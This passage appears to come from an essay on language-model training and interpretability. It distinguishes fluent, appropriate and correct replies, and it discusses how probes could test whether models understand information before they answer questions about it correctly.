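Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate three properties of a reply. A reply is fluent if it reads like normal language, appropriate if it is the kind of reply the question calls for, and correct if it gives the right answer. These are possible replies to "What is the capital of Japan?"

| Reply | Fluent | Appropriate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
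| "Japan has many islands." | Yes | No | No |
| "The capital of Japan is Dushanbe." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Capital Japan Tokyo is." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) makes a related distinction between mastering the patterns of language and using language to do things in the world. GPT-2 was good at the patterns but poor at using them. The Baichuan model's replies to the technology question were fluent before fine-tuning, appropriate but wrong after three epochs, and correct after four.

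The claim that models understand before they can answer mainly concerns correct answers. A model can write a fluent sentence about Japan without knowing the capital, so doing this early in training doesn't contradict the claim. Defining a haiku correctly before being able to recognize one doesn't contradict it either, because reciting a definition requires less than recognizing a poem. The claim can also apply to a detail of fluent text, such as the choice between "is" and "are", if the probe and the answer test the same detail.

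This distinction narrows the claim but doesn't fully defend it. The model that memorized single biographies could write a person's employer correctly, although its hidden states didn't connect the name with the employer. If defenders can dismiss any early correct answer like this as fluent text that happens to be true, no evidence could count against the claim.

Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which answers count. They could use questions where common words and short sequences favor a wrong answer, and ask each in several wordings. A model would need more than fluency to answer these reliably. The relative-clause prompts already do part of this for grammar. If a model began answering factual questions of this kind correctly before a good probe could find the information the answers require, the claim that understanding comes first would fail.
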